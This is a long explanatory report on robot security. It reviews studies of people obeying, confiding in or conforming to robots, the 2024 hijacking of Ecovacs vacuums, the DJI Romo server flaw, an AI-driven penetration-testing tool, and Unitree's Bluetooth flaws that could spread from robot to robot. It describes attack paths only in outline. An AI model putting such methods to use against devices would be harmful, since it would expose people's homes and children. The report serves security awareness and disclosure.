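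The main problem with the study is that no human made the same requests. People hold doors for strangers, chat about their first car and do what a trainer tells them, so the study cannot show how much the robot added. Wolfert and colleagues partly acknowledged this, writing that participants may have done the chores to obey the experimenter, with the robot as a stand-in. The conversations have a similar weakness, because participants had agreed to help evaluate a talking robot and answering its questions was part of the job. The small numbers matter less, since eight people opening a secured door is bad enough for the building's security.

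The robot's novelty makes the results even harder to apply to everyday life. Some staff may have opened the door out of curiosity, while others may have ignored the robot because they didn't know what it was there to do. Staff who had seen Pepper every day for a year might have let it through without thinking, or might have known that it wasn't supposed to be upstairs. The experiment did not follow the same people over time.

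Tony Belpaeme, the robotics professor who worked on the study, told Kaspersky that more human-like robots are generally more persuasive. His experiment used only one kind of robot, so it did not test this claim.

An outsider may not need to persuade anyone if the robot already has access. In 2022, researchers at the security company Cynerio found flaws in the control servers of robots that deliver hospital supplies. The robots could enter restricted areas and operate service lifts. According to Kaspersky, the maker fixed the flaws before Cynerio published them.

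### Children, adults and three wrong robots

Belpaeme had earlier helped run a better-controlled experiment on whether people follow robots that are plainly wrong. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant looks at one line and says which of three others has the same length. The answer is easy to see, but the other people in the room, who are secretly working with the experimenter, answer first and sometimes all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's study, participants went along with the group in 32% of those rounds.

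Vollmer and colleagues replaced the secret helpers with three NAO robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots sat around a table with the participant, turned towards the screen, gave their answers aloud and sometimes looked at the participant afterwards. The experimenter made eye contact with them as if they were people. The participant always answered last. Each session had 18 rounds, and in 12 of them all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

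Sixty adults took part. Twenty did the task alone, 20 with three human helpers and 20 with the robots. The human helpers made adults markedly less accurate in the 12 misleading rounds, and 83% of the adults' wrong answers in those rounds matched the helpers' answers. The robots had no detectable effect.

The 43 children were seven to nine years old and came from a primary school near Plymouth. Twenty-one did the task alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots were less accurate than those working alone in the rounds where the robots gave wrong answers, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.002). They were no less accurate in the rounds where the robots answered correctly, so distraction alone does not explain the drop.

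In the misleading rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Children gave the robots' answer in fewer than 74% of all misleading rounds, because the figure excludes the rounds they answered correctly. Each screen also showed two wrong lines, so wrong answers picked at random would have matched the robots' answer about half the time.

In the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, Belpaeme said without qualification that "adults do not conform to what the robots are saying". But with 20 adults in each group, the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. An earlier experiment with four NAO robots also found that adults resisted. Vollmer and colleagues suggested that adults might respond differently to adult-sized robots.

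The Ghent results are consistent with this. An adult can hold a door for a robot with a pizza as a small favour, without believing anything false, whereas saying that two unequal lines match means denying what one can see.

It is less clear how far children trust robots in particular. Vollmer and colleagues did not have children do the task with other children, because it is hard to get children to act as convincing helpers. Their study therefore does not show whether seven-year-olds taking Asch's test yield more to robots or to classmates. The children may also have deferred to the adult who presented the robots as participants. Vollmer and colleagues replied that this hardly matters in practice, since somebody is always behind a robot. This is especially relevant to a hacked toy, because the child assumes that a parent or a toy company is behind it.

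### Teenagers who knew the answer

Few experiments cover adolescents. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students solve a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. The students, whose average age was 16.5, all came from one class in a technical programme and had recently studied the theorem they needed. Every student produced relevant evidence for the correct solution, in which one angle was twice another. The robot then claimed that the larger angle was four times the smaller one.

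Three students agreed at once. Eleven more agreed after a debate in which the robot gave up to six arguments, such as that the angle simply looked four times as large. Eight never agreed. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared set, as someone who had hijacked a robot might.

The robot had a neutral voice and restrained expressions, claimed no authority and phrased its suggestions tentatively, because the researchers wanted any persuasion to come from its arguments. The result suggests that an outsider would not need a particularly charming robot. But the study did not test the same false claim coming from a human or a plain computer screen, so it is again unclear how much the robot itself contributed. The 22 participants were volunteers, 19 of them male, and some may have agreed just to end the argument. González-Oliveras and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that students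 who often use AI chatbots resist less and that students who are confident in their own mathematics resist more.

### Children who test and tease

Experiments with scripted robots give children little chance to be uncooperative. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave children more freedom. In October 2025 they ran two sessions in which eight children aged six to eleven played with three of Curio's plush chatbot toys, Gabbo, Grem and Grok. The children also drew comics about what might happen next with such a toy.

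The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to place them as friends, companions or authority figures. When the toys misunderstood them or failed to keep up with the game, which happened often, the children stayed and tested them, provoked them and became increasingly adversarial. This is the best recent evidence of children being sceptical of real chatbot toys, and it shows that a child can treat a toy as a social being and still doubt some of what it says.

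Eight children are too few to represent the market, and these eight were unusual. They belonged to a standing group that designs technology with adult researchers, so they already knew the adults and were used to criticising products in front of them. A four-year-old alone in a bedroom with a toy bear may be less likely to argue with it.

Children may also overstate how far they go along with a robot. *Who will you imitate?*, a 2025 study in a school, had children play an imitation game in which a NAO robot sometimes made odd movements. Afterwards, the children said they had copied the robot more than the video recordings showed. The researchers suspected that the children gave the answer they thought was right. Vollmer and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what children did during the task, but surveys that ask children whether they trust a robot cannot avoid it.

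Age seems to affect what makes children trust a chatbot. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school pupils trusted chatbots they had built themselves more than the quality of the design justified. Older pupils' trust depended more on whether a chatbot admitted its limits. The researchers could not separate the effect of age from that of the different settings and lessons. The Swedish teenagers show that cautious people may still be persuaded by a robot that keeps arguing, particularly if it never admits to being unsure.

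How adults describe a robot can also affect how much children trust it. In *The Minds That Matter*, a 2025 study, children saw pictures of robots and heard what each could do. They rated robots described as having any mental capacity as better sources of information and better social partners than a robot described as having none. A toy that tells a child it thinks, feels or misses them may gain trust in the same way. The maker writes those lines to make the toy appealing, but an outsider who takes over the toy can use the trust they have built.

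### A stranger's words from a familiar toy

The experiments suggest that an outsider with the kind of access strangers had to the Bondu, Miko and Eiliko toys would get information from a child more easily than they would get the child to do something dangerous.

The evidence on disclosure is more direct. Wolfert and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which children aged four to six readily told a robot secrets they had been specifically told to keep. Pepper's chat about cycling shows that even adults need little pressure to answer personal questions. Through a toy, an outsider could ask a child one question a day about bedtime, the name of their school or when their parents are out, and each would sound like ordinary play. In the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026), researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children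 to befriend or confide in them. Children would then tell the toy less, so an outsider reading old conversations would also find less.

It is harder to judge from the line experiment whether a child would believe a false statement from a toy. A toy is usually alone, and in Asch's kind of test larger groups are more persuasive than smaller ones. But people conform more when the right answer is unclear, and a child who can see which lines match usually cannot check what a toy says about the world. Vollmer and colleagues tested seven- to nine-year-olds, partly because younger children, the main audience for many talking toys, might not have understood the task.

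In Asch's experiments with adults, conformity fell drastically when a single person in the room disagreed with the group. A parent or older sibling who says "the bear is wrong" might protect a child in a similar way, though Vollmer and colleagues did not test this. It would not help a child who talks to the toy alone, as many children do at bedtime.

None of these studies asked a child to unlock a door, leave the house or keep a dangerous secret from a parent, and an ethics board would probably reject one that did. Predictions that a hacked toy could make a child do such things therefore rest on studies in which adults plugged in USB sticks and children misjudged lines. Nobody has measured the danger, but it is plausible enough to justify protecting the toys.

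We can also learn little from these experiments about how a child would respond to a toy they have known for months. The geometry sessions lasted six to eleven minutes, and even the children in Dangol and colleagues' study met the toys only twice. Over time, a child could come to trust a toy more, or learn how often it talks nonsense. Learning this would not necessarily protect the child, who may take a stranger's odd remark for another of the toy's mistakes and answer back for fun, without telling anyone.

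## Ecovacs and DJI robot vacuums: strangers inside the home

Within about a week in May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in at least three American homes, drove them around and shouted abuse through their loudspeakers. These families had not consented to the hacking, unlike the researchers who made a NAO robot swear as a demonstration. In February 2026, a man in Barcelona who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller found that the company's servers also gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums.

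A hijacked vacuum can intrude further than a hijacked doll because it can carry its camera from room to room and it maps the home as it cleans.

### Three homes in one week

All three families owned a Deebot X2 from the Chinese company Ecovacs. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the cases that October. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his vacuum made a noise like a broken-up radio signal, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. He saw in the app that a stranger was using the live camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began to move again, and a voice shouted racial slurs at the family on the couch.

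According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, Swenson at first thought the trouble was a glitch, even after seeing the stranger's access in the app.

He moved the robot to the garage. On the same day, another Deebot X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through it. Late at night five days later, a third robot in El Paso shouted slurs at its owners until they unplugged it.

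Swenson suspected a teenager jumping from device to device. He was partly relieved that the intruder had been so loud, because the family had kept the robot on the same floor as the main bedroom, where his youngest children showered. The X2 is supposed to play a warning sound when someone uses the camera remotely, but Cyber Daily reports that it did not play in the American cases, so a quiet intruder could have watched for months. Only three cases are known, and nobody has established how many others there were.

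### What researchers had already told Ecovacs

In December 2023, months before the attacks, security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke told a hacker congress in Hamburg that outsiders could get around the four-digit PIN protecting the Ecovacs robots' video. Only the app checked the PIN, not the robot or the server, so an outsider could bypass the check by using different software. The researchers said they had warned Ecovacs before speaking publicly.

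That month, Giese also reported a Bluetooth flaw that let an outsider access a robot's camera and microphone without touching the machine, according to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*. The researchers presented their work again at the Def Con hacking conference in August 2024, covering vacuums, a lawnmower and other Ecovacs robots. Paganini's *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (2024) reported that the company would fix the flaws.

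ABC tested the Bluetooth flaw that autumn. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* describes how the reporter Julian Fell hacked a Deebot X2 from his newsroom, with Giese's help and the owner's permission. The warning sound did not play in this test either.

Bluetooth probably doesn't explain the May attacks. Heise online puts its range at up to 100 metres, and the three homes were in Minnesota, California and Texas. One person could not have been near all of them within days, though separate attackers could each have been near one.

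### Reused passwords or a missing check?

An Ecovacs representative told Swenson that someone must have obtained his login details and used them in credential stuffing, which means trying passwords leaked from one website on many others, because people reuse them. The company told ABC that it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. It had seen login attempts rise to 90 times the daily average, all from one unusual device and location, and had blocked the address they came from.

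A surge like that is consistent with credential stuffing. But as Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* pointed out, a valid password alone should not have given access to the camera or the remote control, because both were also supposed to require the PIN.

The two explanations are compatible. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52327* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the PIN flaw as exploitable by someone who has already logged in. A reused password would have given the intruder the login, and the unchecked PIN would not have stopped them. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The login requirement limits the risk in theory but does little to protect customers whose passwords are already circulating.

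Ecovacs told ABC in October 2024 that it had resolved the PIN problem, but Giese called the fix insufficient. On 17 December, Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024) acknowledged the insecure PIN check, thanked Giese and Luedtke for reporting it, and announced a fix in the app and on the server. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, also dates the server fix to 17 December, so the October claim was premature at best.

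The researchers had found the PIN flaw before the attacks, and Ecovacs took about a year to repair it fully. Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders used it. It is also unclear how the stranger got back into Swenson's robot after Swenson changed his password. The old login may have stayed valid, but that is a guess, and Ecovacs holds the records that could confirm it.

Ecovacs customer service at first did not believe Swenson and repeatedly asked him for a video. He complained that nobody at the company mentioned the PIN problem in any of their conversations.

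In November 2024, almost a year after Giese's report, Ecovacs published new software for eight models to close the Bluetooth flaw. In January 2025 CISA warned that an attacker could combine several flaws to take complete control of some robots. It listed no fix for some of the weaknesses, including a secret Bluetooth key that many robots shared. According to GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025), anyone within range could control any robot that used this key. Ecovacs has since set up a centre where researchers can report flaws.

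### How one login opened thousands of Romos

The Romo is the first robot vacuum from DJI, the Chinese company best known for drones. It costs around $2,000. Sammy Azdoufal, head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties, wanted to drive his Romo with a PlayStation 5 controller because he thought it would be fun.

To do so, he had to write a program that could communicate with DJI's servers as the official app does. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the app and the servers exchanged data. He also extracted his own token, the data that shows the server a user has logged in. When his program connected, nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

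The fault lay in a server called a message broker, which works somewhat like a sorting office. Every few seconds each robot sends the broker a message about its state, and the broker passes the message on to programs that have asked for it. The broker should have gone through two steps:

- It should check whether the token is genuine. Azdoufal's was, so authentication worked as intended.
- It should then check whether the owner of that token may receive messages from this particular robot. DJI's broker did not make this check, so authorisation failed.

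The broker correctly authenticated Azdoufal as a customer but then gave him an owner's access to every robot. He was using his own valid login, so a stronger password would have made no difference.

DJI said it had encrypted the connection throughout. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because encryption protects messages only in transit and Azdoufal's program was one of the recipients. DJI had also designed the Romo to store room maps on the robot, which would normally reduce the risk of a leak, but this did not protect data that the robot sent out while working.

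### What Azdoufal showed and what he said he could do

The Verge's original report, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed* (2026), separates what its journalist saw from what Azdoufal told him. Some other accounts treat everything Azdoufal reported as proven. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that Azdoufal had accidentally commandeered "a global surveillance network".

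| What he could reach | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and cleaning status from thousands of robots | Shown to the journalist live |
| The floor plan of a home | Shown for a robot that a Verge journalist was testing |
| Live camera and microphone | Azdoufal's account; he said he had tested it with a friend |
| Steering other people's robots | Azdoufal's account; he said he had tested it with a friend |

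With only a 14-digit serial number, he found the journalist's robot, saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left and, from another country, produced an accurate map of the home, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. The robots' internet addresses also revealed their approximate locations. His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

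His claims about cameras and steering are plausible, because the official app lets owners control their robots remotely and the servers treated him as the owner. A test with a friend would support the claims for one robot, but it would not prove that he could have opened every camera in the fleet. He had good reason not to try that, since it would have meant spying on strangers.

TechSpot gives a higher total of more than 10,000 devices because it includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. The figure of nearly 7,000 covers the vacuums.

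### Who found the flaw first

DJI told Popular Science that an internal review had found the flaw in late January 2026 and that it had begun repairs immediately. The company said it installed one update on 8 February and completed another on 10 February, both automatically. Popular Science also reports that Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. Its article *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* includes a post on X from 11 February that credits him with finding and reporting the flaw.

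Both versions could be true, because two people can find the same missing check independently. DroneXL acknowledges that DJI may have started its repair before Azdoufal went public. But if DJI's version is right and its staff knew in late January, they left cameras in private homes exposed for more than a week before the first update.

DJI also announced a fix too early. Shortly after a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw, Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of robots still reporting to him. According to The Verge's article of 14 February, this happened on the preceding Tuesday, the day of the second update. DroneXL reported that the first update had not reached all of DJI's servers.

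Azdoufal had found at least two other flaws. One let him view his own Romo's camera without its PIN, much like the Ecovacs problem. The Verge agreed not to describe the other, which it considered serious, while DJI worked on a fix. DJI promised the fix within weeks but had not finished it by 17 February.

DJI has clashed with outside researchers before. DroneXL's editor, who covered the dispute, recalls that in 2017 Kevin Finisterre found secret keys that DJI's developers had left in public code. The keys gave him access to customers' flight logs and passport scans. DJI promised him $30,000, then threatened him with a computer crime law. A researcher who remembers this has a reason to go to a journalist before going to DJI.

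American lawmakers have long called DJI a security threat because it is Chinese, though Popular Science describes the evidence for that as murky. The Romo flaw adds little to that evidence. The missing check was more likely careless than deliberate, since a company that wanted to spy on its customers would hardly need to give every other customer the same access.

### What AI tools change

Azdoufal works with software for a living, so his case does not show that a complete beginner could have done the same. The coding assistant saved him much of the slow work of decoding how the app communicated with the servers. The broker had no sophisticated defence at that point, so the assistant did not have to break one.

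Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to measure how much such tools reduce the work. They tested three robots with CAI, a program in which a language model plans and carries out security tests. Lucas Apa, who co-wrote IOActive's 2017 study of home and industrial robots, was on the team. The testers gave CAI only each product's name. It looked for ways in and tried them, while a human operator guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a company's servers.

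| Robot | Findings | Critical | High | Medium or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 14 | 8 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assigned these severity ratings themselves. Two of the window cleaner's "high" findings are about data protection law, such as giving users no way to request their data, rather than software flaws in the usual sense.

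Many of the flaws are as basic as those in Cayla and CloudPets. The window cleaner and the exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, both accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone nearby. Hookii put the same login details in all its lawnmowers and kept a default administrator password on its server.

Four of the 38 findings lack a working demonstration. Two come from reading the exoskeleton's app code, and one of these is a calculation error that might reverse the instructions to a motor. That would be among the most dangerous flaws in the study, but the team did not trigger it. The other two concern the window cleaner. The team inferred from its chip's usual settings that a maintenance port was probably open. They also once received data about another company's air conditioner through the cleaner's cloud service, but could not reproduce this. Other findings had stronger support,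 but their consequences were not tested. For example, the testers operated the window cleaner's motors without permission from its owner's app and concluded that an attacker could switch off the suction while it was on a window.

CAI took roughly seven hours in total, almost 80% less than the estimated 33 hours for human experts, but the comparison is weak. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the times are approximate and do not come from controlled measurements. In the one human test they mention, an independent team working on the exoskeleton found similar problems in about five hours. The paper's opening claim that such findings once took "months of specialized security research" is hard to reconcile with either the 33-hour estimate or the five-hour test.

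The team also had a commercial reason to report a large effect. Most of its members work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes CAI and markets a protection system for robots. The paper concludes that AI-driven attacks have overtaken existing defences and that such protection systems must develop further. CAI is open-source, so others can check its performance, and the basic flaws exist regardless of the company's commercial interests. The claim that "anyone" can now find such flaws needs a test with people who are not security professionals.

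Even a smaller saving matters for cheap household robots, because few experts would spend a week on a window-cleaning robot without being paid. Makers benefit too. They can run the same tests before they sell a robot, with the full technical documents and no legal risk, while an outsider has to start from the finished product.

Making security flaws cheaper to find doesn't help owners if the maker ignores the reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three companies. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The team then decided not to request entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, because they thought the catalogue did little to get products repaired. That choice is questionable because it makes the flaws harder for owners and shops to look up.

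### One robot or the whole fleet

With the lawnmower, one kind of flaw led to the other. An unprotected maintenance service let the testers take full control of one mower over a local network. On it they found login details that all Hookii's mowers shared. They used these and the default password to reach the company's server, which listed 267 connected mowers, and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. Someone who bought a single mower could have done the same.

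| Flaw | Where the outsider had to be | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|
| HOBOT Bluetooth | Within about 70 metres, according to the radio module's data sheet | Those nearby |
| Ecovacs Bluetooth | Within about 100 metres | Those nearby |
| Ecovacs passwords and PIN | Anywhere | Accounts whose passwords the outsider had |
| DJI server | Anywhere, with one valid login | Nearly 7,000 vacuums |
| Hookii mower and server | On one mower's network, then anywhere | 267 mowers |

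How many homes an attacker can reach depends on more than whether the robots share a secret. Ecovacs put the same Bluetooth key into many robots, so anyone who discovered it could use it against all of them, but an attacker still had to travel to each house. In the password attack, a program can try thousands of accounts from anywhere, but it gets into only those whose owners reused a leaked password. At DJI, the number of exposed homes did not depend on what the owners had done.

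A flaw that exposes one robot at a time may still be the greater danger to a particular person. A stalker who wants to watch one woman needs access only to her robot, and a Bluetooth flaw is enough if he lives next door. He could also use a server flaw if he had the robot's serial number, which is how Azdoufal picked out the journalist's robot among thousands. The number is often printed on the device or its box, so an ex-partner might well have it.

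DJI, like Spiral Toys before it, could repair its server for all customers at once. Ecovacs could do the same when it found that its servers were not checking permissions properly, a flaw that could have let outsiders control robots and see home maps and camera footage. Ecovacs' *Security Announcement* (2025) dates that repair to December 2025, a year after the PIN repair. But to fix the Bluetooth flaw, Ecovacs had to prepare a separate update for each affected model, and a robot that never installs its update remains vulnerable.

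Attacks through a server also leave traces in one place, where the company can look for them. Ecovacs could count login attempts and block an address, but it has no similar way to detect someone outside a house with a Bluetooth transmitter. The traces may still be hard to interpret. On Hookii's server, the testers found that an unknown computer with a Slovenian internet address had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. It might have belonged to a supplier, or to an intruder who had found the open server before the testers did.

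## Unitree walking robots: a flaw that could spread from robot to robot

An attacker had to come within range of each Cayla doll or Ecovacs vacuum to hijack it by Bluetooth. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could remove this limit, because an infected robot could attack the next one itself.

### The robots and their buyers

Unitree makes humanoid robots and four-legged robots, usually called robot dogs, such as the Go2 and the B2. The G1, a humanoid, is 1.27 metres tall and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) gives its price as $20,000, though sellers have advertised it for around $16,000. The larger H1 costs more than $90,000.

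Unitree (2026) reported shipping over 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Few went to families. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, citing the news site Tech Times, reports that universities, research institutions and individual developers accounted for 74% of that year's humanoid sales. Police forces also use Unitree's robot dogs. Nottinghamshire police in England had begun testing a Go2 by September 2025, and one of the researchers who found the flaw said the force ignored his attempts to warn it before publication.

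### The same key in every robot

Owners connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network details from a phone over Bluetooth. Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found that a stranger could use the same set-up channel to take complete control of the robot, and named the flaw UniPwn. Finisterre had found DJI's exposed keys in 2017.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 as affected. These models share firmware, the software built into a device, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in NVD, the US government's catalogue of flaws. An advisory from the hacker group AHA!, also titled *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), gives the tested versions as 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and 1.30 to 1.4.4 on the G1. AHA! concluded that all robots of these four models with up-to-date firmware were vulnerable.

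Unitree had encrypted the set-up messages, but with the same secret key in every robot, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could send messages to all the others. Makris had posted the key publicly in July. The robots also used this key to check who was connecting, so they could not distinguish an owner from anyone else who had it. The set-up program did not properly check the settings it received, so a malicious message could make the robot run commands with the highest level of access.

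That level of access gave an outsider control of the whole machine. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could install a hidden program that sent data out and blocked firmware updates. In that case, a fix from Unitree might never reach the infected robot.

### How an infection could spread

A robot's Bluetooth radio can send messages as well as receive them. An infected Unitree robot would have the radio and the key needed to get into another. It would not need the internet, and Unitree could not stop the infection by repairing a server. Humanoid Guide gives the range as about 30 metres.

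The Ecovacs robots also shared a Bluetooth key, but robot vacuums rarely leave the house. Unitree's robots can walk, and owners take them to demonstrations and trade fairs. AHA! imagined an attacker who takes control of a police robot at a hostage scene or during bomb disposal, then walks it towards other robots to infect them.

Whether an infection grows or dies out depends on a simple product:

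new infections per robot = vulnerable robots met × chance of infection at each meeting

The first number is how many meetings an infected robot has before someone switches it off or cleans it. If the result is above one, each infected robot infects more than one other on average and new cases increase, but if it is below one, the infection dies out.

In an example with invented numbers, an infected robot in a busy laboratory meets four vulnerable robots and has a 50% chance of infecting each, so it causes 4 × 0.5 = 2 new infections on average. At that rate, those two robots infect four more, and those four infect eight, which brings the total to 15 after three rounds, including the first robot. If the laboratory keeps its robots apart so that each meets only one other, each infected robot causes an average of 0.5 new infections, and an outbreak reaches an average of two robots, including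 the first.

The laboratory could stop the growth by repairing three of every four robots. An infected robot would then meet only one vulnerable robot instead of four, and would again cause 0.5 new infections on average.

Nobody has measured either number for Unitree's robots. Both probably vary a great deal by place, so a worldwide average would mean little. If a university kept ten G1s in one hall, the infection could quickly reach all of them, but it would then stop spreading unless somebody took a robot elsewhere. With a few thousand humanoids scattered around the world, an outbreak in one building is much easier to imagine than a global one. Robot dogs had the same flaw, so they would give the infection more chances to spread.

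The researchers said UniPwn could spread this way, but in the demonstration they described to IEEE Spectrum, they restarted a robot. The first reported test of robot-to-robot spread used a newer flaw. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that one hacked G1 could automatically attack another. He reproduced the underlying flaws on four robots but tested the spread on only two, in the same room, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian computer security magazine Хакер.

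No researcher or agency that has described these flaws reports an infection outside a test. AHA! recorded only a proof of concept for UniPwn. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the newer Bluetooth flaw as absent from the US list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is only partly reassuring, because an owner might mistake a quiet infection for an ordinary fault or not notice it at all.

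### A year of partial repairs

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s timeline, and it stopped answering that month. The researchers published on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that the recent updates did not fix the flaw.

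Makris had dealt with Unitree before, over a remote-access flaw in its older Go1 robot dog. TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* reports that the company attributed that flaw to hackers who had obtained the management key of an outside supplier's service. Makris asked whether Unitree was adding such flaws on purpose or developing its software sloppily, and called both answers "equally bad". They are equally bad for the owner of an exposed robot, but they call for different remedies, and a maker that wanted secret access for itself would be unlikely to choose a key that any stranger can use.

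It is unclear whether or when Unitree fully fixed UniPwn. Humanoid Guide reported that independent researchers had not documented a public patch. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described how Benn Jordan, who investigates consumer technology, ran commands on a Unitree dog through its Wi-Fi settings. Without the dog's firmware version, we can't tell whether the attack would have worked on an updated one.

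Laflamme attacked the EDU edition of the G1 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and needed a secret key specific to each robot. The newest G1 version in AHA!'s tests was 1.4.4, so Unitree probably abandoned the shared key around version 1.4.5, at least on the EDU edition.

Under the new arrangement, Unitree's server would send a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the robot was theirs. DJI's server for its vacuums had the same kind of flaw. An attacker could then use further errors in the G1's firmware to take full control of the robot.

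Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server in July 2026, before Laflamme published. According to Хакер, an attacker now needs access to an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The fix presumably made automatic spread much harder, since an infected G1 could no longer request its neighbour's key. A server fix could not have stopped UniPwn in the same way, because every robot already carried the key that attack needed.

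The firmware took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any repaired version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it himself.

Laflamme described his cooperation with Unitree as close to ideal, and the company paid him at least $5,000. Others had given up on Unitree by then. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), AHA! published another of Makris's findings in February 2026 without telling Unitree first, citing past hostility. Outsiders could get the key protecting firmware updates, apparently for every current Unitree model, and use it to alter an update that a robot would then accept. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) adds that there was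 no publicly known way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. AHA!'s frustration is understandable, but its decision left owners waiting for a repair that Unitree had no chance to prepare in advance.

In 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which most owners cannot do.

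### What the G1 sent to outside servers

Alias Robotics had also taken apart its own G1 and monitored its connections. The full results appeared in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) a day before UniPwn became public. *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, a shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, combined these results with the Bluetooth findings.

Within five seconds of starting, the robot connected to two outside servers. Every 300 seconds it sent a status message of about 4,500 bytes, containing battery voltages and temperatures, the tilt of the body, the position of each joint, and a list of running programs. An engineer could use this data to spot a failing motor, but it would also show when a laboratory was using its robot.

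Both papers call the G1 a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which would require more data than joint positions. The G1 has microphones, a depth camera and a laser scanner. Mayoral-Vilches found internal data streams from these sensors, as well as software that could send video to the cloud. He writes in his summary that the robot transmitted audio and visual data to outside servers, but in the shorter paper the team acknowledges that it could not confirm this with its limited inspection.

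His own figures make it unlikely for the connections he measured. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, which together is about 3 kilobits per second. That is less than an ordinary phone call needs and far too little for video. But the paper gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the first server alone, which would have produced about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, some 400 times the recorded total.

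Two or three status messages would account for only about 14,000 bytes, so the robot must have sent other data too. Its chat function used a separate connection, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues thought could carry transcripts of conversations.

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording or sending data. He concluded that it broke European data protection law, though this is his reading, not a regulator's finding. His claim that there was no privacy policy is too broad. Unitree had one for its app by May 2024, covering internet addresses and usage records. Another, for the Go2, lists circumstances in which Unitree may collect personal information without permission, including national security. Still, a general app policy is a poor way to tell G1 owners that their robot sends a report every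 five minutes.

In its September 2025 statement, Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company also said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region, and that it does not collect private data without consent. Unitree also promised to manage permissions better.

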